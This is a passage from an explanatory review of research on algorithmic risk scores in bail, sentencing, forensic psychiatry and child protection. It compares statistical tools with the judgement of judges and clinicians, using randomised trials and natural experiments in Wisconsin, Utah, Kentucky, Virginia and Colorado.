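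This is a strong argument against preventive detention, but it applies whether or not a judge uses an algorithm. If a tool cannot identify people dangerous enough to jail, a judge with the same few facts probably cannot either. Without the score, the judge would still jail people based on a private guess.

Defenders of the tools therefore say that the fair comparison is with unaided officials. Chouldechova, whose equation critics often cite, warns against abandoning data-driven tools over negative headlines, because the tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. Officials also create disparities, as New York's bail decisions showed. Rules that committees write by hand can also fail to serve their purpose. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households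 with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely explained why. They would have had to state their goal to use a predictive tool.

However, the same textbook chapter rejects the comparison between software and an unaided individual. Public agencies have written rules, duties to give reasons and rights of appeal because people are inconsistent and hard to read. Software that takes over an agency's work replaces part of that procedure as well as a person's judgement, so on this view the opacity of human minds does not justify opaque software.

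How much this matters depends on the protections people have now. Utah judges who set bail without a hearing gave defendants very little protection, and a published list of points would give a defence lawyer more to check. A benefits applicant who can explain the case to a caseworker, receive written reasons and appeal has much more to lose. The evidence on accuracy is also mixed, with opposite results in New York and Dane County. Wang and colleagues reasonably propose making developers prove that a tool is better than what it replaces. But an agency that rejects a tool still needs to find out how often its own officials are wrong and which people they are wrong about.

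## What an experienced person sees that the record leaves out

Officials who distrust risk scores often say that experience reveals things in a case that no formula could capture. To test this claim, researchers must first separate insight from impressions that only feel informative. In the notation used earlier, a formula uses only the recorded facts, X, while a person also sees unrecorded ones, U. Insight is private information, the part of U that helps to predict the outcome or bears on the right decision in some other way. An impression that does neither is noise, even if the judge feels it strongly. A prosecutor's remark that the defendant threatened a witness helps to predict the outcome. A defendant's care for a disabled parent may not change her chance of returning to court, but it may be a reason for mercy.

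Tests of accuracy can detect only information that predicts the outcome. Most of the research is about this kind of information, and its results are less favourable to experienced people than they might expect.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

In Meehl's best-known example, a formula uses a professor's habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible forecaster would now ignore the formula, which has no weight for broken legs because they are too rare in past data to estimate one. A broken leg is also easy to verify and all but settles the question, unlike a defendant's nervous manner.

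Meehl warned that people who are free to override a formula see "broken legs", or exceptions, too often. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts in 100 cases and gets 76 right. Five of its 24 mistakes are real exceptions, and an official who reverses only those five forecasts gets 81 right. But if the official also reverses ten of the other 95 forecasts, on hunches unrelated to the outcome, about eight of those ten were already correct. Reversing them spoils eight correct forecasts and fixes two. The official ends with 75 right, one fewer than the formula alone, despite catching every real exception. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding improves on the formula only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

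*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a test for exceptions that Robyn Dawes ran at the University of Oregon. The psychology department was about to screen out applicants for graduate study whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Dawes told the admissions committee that the screening had begun, but secretly passed on any applicant below the line who seemed to have a special strength that the numbers missed. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the line with a special strength, another above it had a comparable strength. The experiment shows only that the committee would have rejected these applicants anyway, since nobody learned how they would have done as students.

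Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania met prisoners, read their files and rated each person's prospects and risk of future crime. The parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the people it released failed within a year, for instance by committing a crime or absconding. Dawes and colleagues report that the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to who failed. The largest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and violations of prison rules) reached 0.22. That is still weak, but the interviewers had access to the same facts and also spoke with the prisoners.

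The interviewers may have shown insight in refusing parole to the other 15% of prisoners, whose behaviour outside prison nobody could observe. Among the people released, the interviewers' ratings of how likely someone was to be assaultive had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of any new crime. A record of whether the person had used heroin correlated more strongly, at 0.45.

Dawes and colleagues cite two medical studies in which doctors did better than a formula. In both, the doctors had examined the patients and so had information that the formula lacked. This advantage may not last, because once someone identifies and records the useful fact, a formula can use it too. One of the two formulas was a scoring system for intensive care patients, and a later version did better than doctors' judgement.

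### A test for human expertise

An official can be less accurate than a formula overall and still know something the formula leaves out. Comparing their error rates would not reveal this. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) therefore ask whether a person's forecasts still correlate with the outcome among cases with identical recorded data.

A doctor sees two patients who look the same in the data, admits one to hospital and sends the other home. One of the two later becomes seriously ill. If the doctor has no useful information beyond the data, then over many such pairs, the patient who becomes ill should be the one admitted about half the time. A doctor who admits the right patient much more often than that must be using information missing from the data.

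The hypothesis that the person adds nothing means that their forecast and the outcome Y are independent once the recorded data X are fixed. To test it, Alur and colleagues pair cases with the same X and swap the two forecasts in each pair at random. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled forecasts do at least as well as the real ones. If that almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the person's success. The test doesn't require a model of how the person thinks, and its result applies to every algorithm limited to the same data.

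Alur and colleagues tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

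| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome. It is fairer to compare the doctors with the middle row, where the score was almost as safe as they were and admitted fewer people needlessly.

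If accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital might as well let the score decide. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have changed the number of mistakes in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it would have led to more mistakes. One possible reason is that a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The nine facts don't include this.

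This is good evidence that the doctors had insight, though their insight seldom made a difference. In the other 956 pairs, either the doctors treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. The test does not show how to combine the doctors' knowledge with the score, and Alur and colleagues caution that it ignores any effect of the decision on the outcome. That effect is a serious obstacle in bail cases because of selective labels, whereas a hospital can find out what happened to patients whether or not it admitted them.

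### Magistrates who follow formulas of their own

Even without knowing the outcomes, researchers can find out how often a judge's decisions depend on something outside the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Under a court settlement, the county automatically releases most people accused of minor offences. Others, such as those accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial, get a hearing. The magistrate hears from a prosecutor and a public defender, then chooses between a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, and a secured bond, which does. In this sample, 82.5% of defendants did not get a personal bond.

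For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for short decision trees that reproduced the magistrate's choices from recorded facts such as age, charge and previous warrants. They collected every tree that came within 1% of the best one, then set aside the cases where none of these trees matched the magistrate's choice. These cases made up about 18% of the total, ranging from 2% to 33% for individual magistrates.

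The team read a sample of 100 of these cases, including the reasons the magistrates had written, and found an explanation for all of them:

- Some were errors in the data. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond.
- Others turned on events outside the county. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which the county's data did not show.
- The rest involved details that the data left out. Two men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and got a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby, and did not.

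Being in custody elsewhere is close to a real broken-leg case, because it changes what a missed hearing means. But the study had no data on what defendants did after release, so it cannot show that the magistrates' reasons predicted anything. Anyone looking for a reason in a magistrate's written justification is also likely to find one. A stronger test would add 100 cases that did fit the formulas and have someone read both groups without knowing which cases were which. If the added cases contained just as many unusual details, those details would explain little about why the other cases did not fit.

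With the unexplained cases removed, a single decision tree with at most five questions in a row reproduced at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. Removing those cases inflated the result, because they were the ones that formulas had failed to fit. In the full data, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 60% for one magistrate to 99% for another. Still, for most magistrates, much of what might look like individual judgement follows a few regular patterns.

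The patterns differ between magistrates, which is an example of stable pattern noise. Age mattered for all 21, and race was among the more important factors for 12. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the formulas for two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases.

Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases, giving most weight to important facts such as the type of offence and age. The same magistrate decided two such cases the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The researchers call the 55% close to random guessing, but that comparison needs care. When 82.5% of decisions go one way, two decisions picked at random from the whole dataset will match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), so the 55% cannot come from a simple random sample of the cases. The researchers drew about 1,000 comparisons for every pair of magistrates,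 regardless of how many cases each had decided, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both come from the same set of comparisons. Some of the gap may still reflect differences in caseload. A computer model could correctly guess which magistrate had heard a case 13% of the time, against 5% by chance, so the magistrates did not all see the same mix of defendants.

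### Judges whose overrides help

In a large mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues could compare judges' overrides with what defendants later did. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

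A judge may override a recommendation just because she is more lenient than the people who set the threshold. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Any remaining difference in outcomes then reflected which defendants the judge chose to release.

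When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. About 69% would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Of the people they released, 15.9% missed court or had a new arrest, but the estimated rate if they had released everyone was 14.7%. Taken literally, this means the people in jail were less risky than the people released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges would have been doing little to keep dangerous people in jail.

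The 10% who did better were probably not just lucky. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for chance variation. Angelova and colleagues compared likely weak judges with the rest and found that the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but differed in how they used information outside the record.

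To show this, the researchers modelled each group's usual decisions, using only the recorded facts to predict whom its judges would release. The stronger judges did better than their model, so their departures from it contained useful information. The weaker judges would have made fewer mistakes if they had followed their own usual rules and ignored whatever else they noticed.

The weaker judges seem to have reacted to facts that predicted little, as they were especially reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address. They paid less attention than the stronger judges to warnings from pretrial staff, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict trouble. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the report did not show what a defendant could afford. The stronger judges were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug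 and alcohol problems.

The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges gave more to mental health, addiction and money.

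A court could not easily use these results to decide which judges to trust, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise, and years of experience, political party and legal training did not predict who did well. Police work was the only background that mattered. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

Judges in this city usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report that included details the algorithm did not use. Some of the best judges' private information was therefore already on paper, and a better algorithm might learn to use it. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's simple score with more advanced machine learning that used the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

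### Checklists with a human conclusion

Forensic psychologists, who assess offenders and patients for courts and secure hospitals, have long used a compromise between formulas and free judgement called structured professional judgement. The clinician uses a checklist of facts to consider but decides the final rating using their own judgement. *The utility of the Historical Clinical Risk -20 Scale as a predictor* attributes the growth of such methods to doubts about the accuracy of unstructured assessments.

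The HCR-20, which assesses the risk of violence, is one of the most widely used checklists, according to *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*. It has ten items about the person's history, five about their present mental state and five about how staff will manage the risk in future. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* explains that the clinician scores each item 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if present. The clinician then considers how much each factor matters for this person, works out how violence might come about, plans how to prevent it, and rates the risk as low, moderate or high. The total does not determine the rating, so the clinician can take account of a decisive fact that the score misses. For example, a patient with few points who has made a specific, credible threat can still get a high rating.

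The checklist also deals with a weakness of purely statistical scales. *Is it possible to use the HCR-20 V2 to assess the risk* notes that those scales rely on past facts and that critics fault them for missing change, especially after treatment. A hospital deciding whether to move a patient to lower security needs to know about such change, but a score made up of old convictions stays the same whatever the patient does.

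*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports the main objection, which is that clinicians still combine the evidence informally in the last steps. Meehl thought combining evidence was best left to a formula.

The evidence on accuracy does not clearly favour either method. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* cites AUC values of 0.69 to 0.77 for the Spanish version of the HCR-20 among long-term psychiatric patients. These values are slightly above the usual range for pretrial tools, but those tools predict different outcomes in different people, so the comparison is not a fair one. In *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction* (2010), Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid pooled studies of nine instruments, including the HCR-20 and several statistical scales, and found that they predicted violence about equally well.

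A more direct test of insight is whether the clinician's final rating predicts better than the sum of the same 20 items. Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart found in 2003 that the rating added predictive power beyond the sum for patients released from a forensic hospital, but results elsewhere are mixed. The structure does seem to prevent the kind of failure seen in the Pennsylvania interviews, where ratings had almost no relation to what happened. However, completing an HCR-20 takes time because the clinician needs a detailed file and usually an interview, while a bail commissioner has only minutes.

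### Losing the skill

An agency that keeps people in the process to catch rare exceptions relies on them to stay good at it. A study of bowel examinations suggests that this ability can fade. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software.

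The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so something else may have changed. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Each doctor had built up their skill over more than 2,000 procedures, and three months is a short time in which to lose it. They may have lost a habit of attention instead, which would still matter to a patient whose growth they missed.

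People who start work with AI may never acquire the skill. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026), software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, and those without it averaged 67%. The test came soon after a short task, so it does not show how the groups would compare after months of work.

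How far these findings apply to courts depends on which skill is at risk. Doctors get laboratory results on the growths they remove, whereas judges rarely learn whether a forecast was right. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city forecast badly, and the experienced ones did no better than the rest, so judges like these have little forecasting skill to lose if they rely on a score instead.

Finding facts is a separate skill. The Harris County magistrate who learned why a defendant had missed court needed someone to raise the point and had to see why it was important. Social workers depend on this skill even more, because they must get frightened or hostile people to talk. Caseworkers elsewhere have caught faulty scores, which is hard to do without first forming a view of the family. A worker who starts from the score may ask fewer questions and so leave out of the file answers that a colleague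 or a better algorithm could have used.

An agency could protect the skill by having staff record their own assessment before they see the score, at least in a random share of cases. This would take some time, but it would also produce the forecasts needed to run Alur and colleagues' test on the agency's own staff, wherever the outcomes can be observed.

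## What judges do when they are given a score

A risk score can affect a defendant only if it changes the judge's decision. Comparing a court's decisions before and after it adopts a score is a weak test of this, because laws, policing and the mix of defendants also change. Two randomised trials, in Wisconsin and Utah, avoid this problem. In Kentucky and Virginia, policy changes created natural experiments in which some defendants received a recommendation and similar defendants did not.

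### The Dane County trial

A clerk in Dane County numbered cases in the order they came in. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors did not know which number would come next, so they could not steer a case into either group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first cases of 1,891 people. The same judge decided the cases in both groups, so the trial shows how one person reacted to the score.

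The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published from this trial give the following rates of cash bail:

| Recommendation | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The printout shifted the judge's decisions slightly towards its recommendation, whether that was for or against cash bail. The two shifts cancelled out, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

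To measure accuracy, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two outcomes as errors: cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who then got into trouble. The first kind can't be observed directly because of selective labels. But the cases that came with a printout were chosen at random, so the groups with and without one should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, that group must have fewer needless cash bails. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

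In the preliminary counts for new arrests, the judge without the PSA gave signature bonds to 494 people who had no new arrest and 211 who had one, out of 943. With the PSA, the figures were 503 and 202 out of 948. Needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points and mistaken signature bonds by about 1.1, so the two errors together fell by about 1.7 points. The margin of error on this simple comparison is about 7 points either way, so it could easily miss a modest benefit or harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues got more precise estimates by adjusting for the facts of each case, and still found no significant change for missed hearings, new arrests or violent arrests.

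The first analysis also suggested that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women. Cash bail fell from 21% to 16% of women's cases, but the trial included only 400 women and the drop amounts to eight people, so it may be due to chance. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

The lack of an overall effect has several possible explanations. The judge had already heard about the defendant's record from the prosecutor, so the score may have added little. A judge who sees the printout in half of all cases may also learn roughly how the formula works and apply it from memory in the other half, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike.

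### What if the judge had always followed the recommendation?

Nobody in Dane County received a decision from the algorithm alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The range was still narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, particularly on non-white defendants. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%.

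Whether the judge or the algorithm did better overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with the outcome it is meant to prevent. The judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, or at least 0.35 times as bad as an arrest for a violent crime. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

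This result reflects Dane County's policy as well as the PSA, because a more lenient local framework using the same scores would have produced fewer needless cash bails.

The researchers also gave the facts behind the PSA to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between the two bonds. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. But they did not give it the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, and it is much weaker than current models, so this is poor evidence about what a language model could do with a full case file.

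### The Utah trial

Utah's judges had less information because they decided without a hearing. Imai and colleagues randomised by defendant, so that anyone arrested again stayed in the same group, and analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Among all cases where the judge was not shown the PSA, 52.7% resulted in cash bail although the tool recommended release, compared with 46.1% where the judge was shown it.

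These percentages include cases where the tool did not recommend release. The rates of cash bail for each recommendation are clearer:

| Recommendation | Judges without the PSA | Judges with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 80% | 72% |
| Other | 85% | 84% |
| All cases | 82% | 76% |

Without the score, judges treated the two kinds of defendant almost alike. With it, they released more of the people the tool recommended for release, but they still rejected nearly three-quarters of those recommendations.

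The paper's figures also imply that about 16% of all defendants in the group without the PSA were arrested again within two years, compared with 17% in the group with it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The PSA spared about 5 people in 100 from cash bail, with at most a small rise in arrests.

The score may have had more influence in Utah because the judges knew less about each defendant. It could also change more decisions there, because Utah's judges were much harsher than the score's recommendations. Two trials are too few to tell which of these mattered more.

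### Triage scores

Cash bail can prevent a crime, but it can also cause one, for example if a person loses a job while in jail. A score that estimates only the risk on release misses both effects. Imai and colleagues therefore propose a triage score, which considers what would happen under each decision. It divides defendants into four groups:

| Group | Outcome if released without cash bail | Outcome if given cash bail |
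|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

"Hopeless" means only that cash bail makes no difference. Drug treatment or closer supervision might still help.

Take two invented sets of 100 defendants. In each, 30 people would have a new arrest if released, so everyone has a risk score of 30%. In the first set, cash bail would prevent 20 of those arrests and cause none, leaving 10. In the second, it would prevent 5 and cause 10, for a total of 35. If a new arrest counts as a harm of 1 and cash bail as a harm of c, cash bail is worthwhile when

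chance of arrest if released − chance of arrest with cash bail > c

If c is 0.1, cash bail is worthwhile for the first set, where the difference is 0.2, but not for the second, where it is −0.05. A rule based on risk alone would impose cash bail on both sets, because 30% exceeds 10%.

A court cannot observe which group a defendant belongs to, because it sees the result of only one decision for each defendant. The formula needs only averages, which researchers can estimate if similar defendants received different decisions. In Utah, the researchers had nearly ideal data for this because they obtained everything the judge had seen, including the officer's statement. They used a language model to convert the statement into numerical features.

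A court may also object to imposing cash bail on a safe person even when the averages favour it. The method allows for this with an extra penalty, which the paper calls regret. The result depends on the values people choose. When Imai and colleagues gave the harm of cash bail a lot of weight, judges with the PSA tended to do better, because they imposed cash bail less often. At other values the comparison was unclear or favoured judges without the PSA. The paper offers a way to evaluate decisions, not a triage score that a court could use.

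### A recommendation without a new score in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges set bail by telephone. A court officer interviewed the arrested person, worked out a risk level and called a judge, who decided within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

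Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, The Intercept (2020) reports. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges were returning to their old habits.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the prediction of risk from the advice about what to do. Courts usually introduce the two together. Officers were already calculating the risk levels before June 2011, and the formula stayed the same. The law added advice only for low and moderate scores, so high-risk cases served as a comparison.

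Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised this by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of the increase might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them compulsory. Albright estimated that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the threshold.

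Another check was limited to people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score gave judges no new information, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points. This is good evidence that the advice influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about risk.

The legislature had also chosen a generous threshold. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and the law recommended leniency for anyone below 14, which covered about 90% of cases. The legislature could have used the same predictions to set a much harsher policy. A threshold of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

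The share of people released without money bail rose by a similar amount, 10 to 20 percentage points, across the scores that the recommendation covered. People just below the threshold therefore gained more in proportion to their earlier chances. The share rose by 10 points from 18% at a score of 13, and by 15 points from 60% at a score of 0. In the research on Kentucky that Narayanan cites, white defendants gained more than Black defendants.

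### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia added two risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. One was meant to keep low-risk people convicted of non-violent crimes out of jail and prison. The other allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final decision in both cases.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a threshold, who should be nearly alike except for the recommendation. Non-violent offenders who just qualified for an alternative to custody were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their threshold were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34% longer.

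The scores clearly affected decisions, but fewer than half of the non-violent offenders recommended for an alternative to custody received one. Longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers, so the overall use of custody for non-violent offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

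This was partly because judges had other aims. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of custody would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. Because judges used their discretion, it rose by 4.

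Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether time in custody made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which could have hidden a benefit from the score. They found that custody reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The score's limited accuracy is a more plausible factor. Even a model the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could sort many defendants by risk.

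The study found no effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the simulation implied slightly more reoffending. Judges who ignored the tool therefore kept more people in custody than the legislature wanted, but they also spared young people longer sentences, an effect the legislature may not have considered.

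### Distrust, habit, other aims and blame

Some judges doubt the scores. *Judging Risk*, a survey of judges in Virginia, found them sharply divided over risk assessment at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac interpret the declining use of the score as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Distrust can also be reasonable, since following every recommendation in Dane County would have led to worse decisions.

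Habit fits the Kentucky evidence better than objection on principle does. If judges had rejected the recommendations on principle, their decisions should have changed little from the start, but they changed quickly and then drifted back. However, nobody recorded the judges' reasons over those years, and a few bad experiences with released defendants could have produced the same pattern.

Virginia judges' leniency towards young people is the clearest evidence that judges have aims other than reducing risk. A more accurate score would not remove this kind of departure from the score, and could make it worse by giving even more weight to youth as a risk factor.

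Fear of blame could explain why recommendations affect judges' decisions even when they contain no new information. A judge's mistake is public if someone they release commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out if they jail someone who would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected harm to their own reputation from each choice. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of getting into trouble if released, and the blame would do 10 units of harm, so the expected harm is 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the person in jail, which would do 3 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1.5 and the judge sets bail. If a recommendation for release halves the blame, the expected harm from release falls to 1 and the judge releases the defendant, although the risk of trouble is the same.

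Virginia's sex offender score authorised only longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection if they were lenient. In interviews, many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. New York judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it.

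The wish to avoid blame can also make judges harsher, because a judge who releases someone against a recommendation for detention is more exposed to blame than one who had no recommendation. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment. The shifts in both directions in Dane County are consistent with this account, but they would also occur if the judge found the score informative.

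Fear of blame is only one possible explanation for the Kentucky results. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, since it came from the legislature. Overriding it also took a little effort, because the judge had to give a reason. Albright's evidence shows that advice can affect decisions without adding new information, but separating these motives would require a different test, such as comparing judges who face re-election soon with those who do not.

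### Automation bias in court

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges generally over-rely on algorithms, although many lawyers fear they will. They pointed to frequent overrides and the declining use of Virginia's score. Laboratory studies also show modest effects. In one they describe, participants changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases.

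However, a judge who rejects many recommendations can still accept others too easily. Albright cites a better test by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, who studied sentencing guidelines that officials had miscalculated. When an error made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the judge's sentence tended to shift in the same direction, so judges had evidently missed some of the errors. The guidelines were not risk scores, but the finding suggests that counting overrides is a poor way to detect automation bias. A court could learn more by checking whether judges notice when a recommendation is based on wrong facts.

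### Whether the scores made judges more alike

None of these studies measured whether a risk score made judges more consistent with one another. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, describe the hope that the tools would standardise decisions. Testing this would mean comparing how much judges' decisions differ with and without the score. A change in the average decision or in accuracy does not show whether those differences grew, shrank or stayed the same.

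For example, two judges with similar caseloads might set cash bail for 40% and 60% of low-risk defendants. If only the harsher judge responds to a new recommendation for release, and drops to 45%, the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 5. If only the more lenient judge responds, and drops to 25%, the gap grows to 35 points. The average of their two rates falls by 7.5 points in both cases.

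Judges differ in how they respond to scores. *Judging Risk* found their use of the score in Virginia "highly variable", and in Kentucky judges' responses differed between rural and urban counties. Scores could therefore have widened some of the gaps between judges' decisions. The binding federal sentencing guidelines narrowed such gaps, but judges had much less freedom to ignore them than they have to ignore a score.

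The Dane County trial cannot show whether scores reduce differences between judges, because it had only one judge. That judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and 76% with it, which suggests slightly more consistent use of the formula. Utah's trial involved several judges, but the published analysis combines their decisions. Researchers could measure level noise from the same data by comparing how much release rates varied between judges with and without the score, provided each judge heard enough cases and the court assigned cases more or less at random. To measure pattern noise as well, they would need to give the same files to many judges, some with the score and some without.

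## What child protection workers do when they are given a score

Risk scores have made little measurable difference to the accuracy of judges' decisions, but the results in child protection are more encouraging. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams have only minutes to discuss each report. The score, from 1 to 20, summarises a family's recorded history but not the new allegation.

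Workers' training before the trial covered cases where the score and the allegation conflict. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family's history is clean. A long history does not justify investigating a new allegation that does not amount to abuse or neglect.

The formula ranks children a little better than most pretrial tools rank defendants, with an AUC of 0.76. The screen also shows the chance that the agency will remove the child within two years, which is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Workers could look up nearly all the underlying facts themselves, but they had to do so during the meeting.

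### The Colorado trial

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly assigned households to two groups, and teams could see the score for only one of them. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records rather than removals to foster care, which are partly the agency's own choice. The records cover children whether or not an investigator visited, which avoids much of the selective labels problem found in bail research. Grimon and Mills began counting 30 days after the report, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem.

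| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
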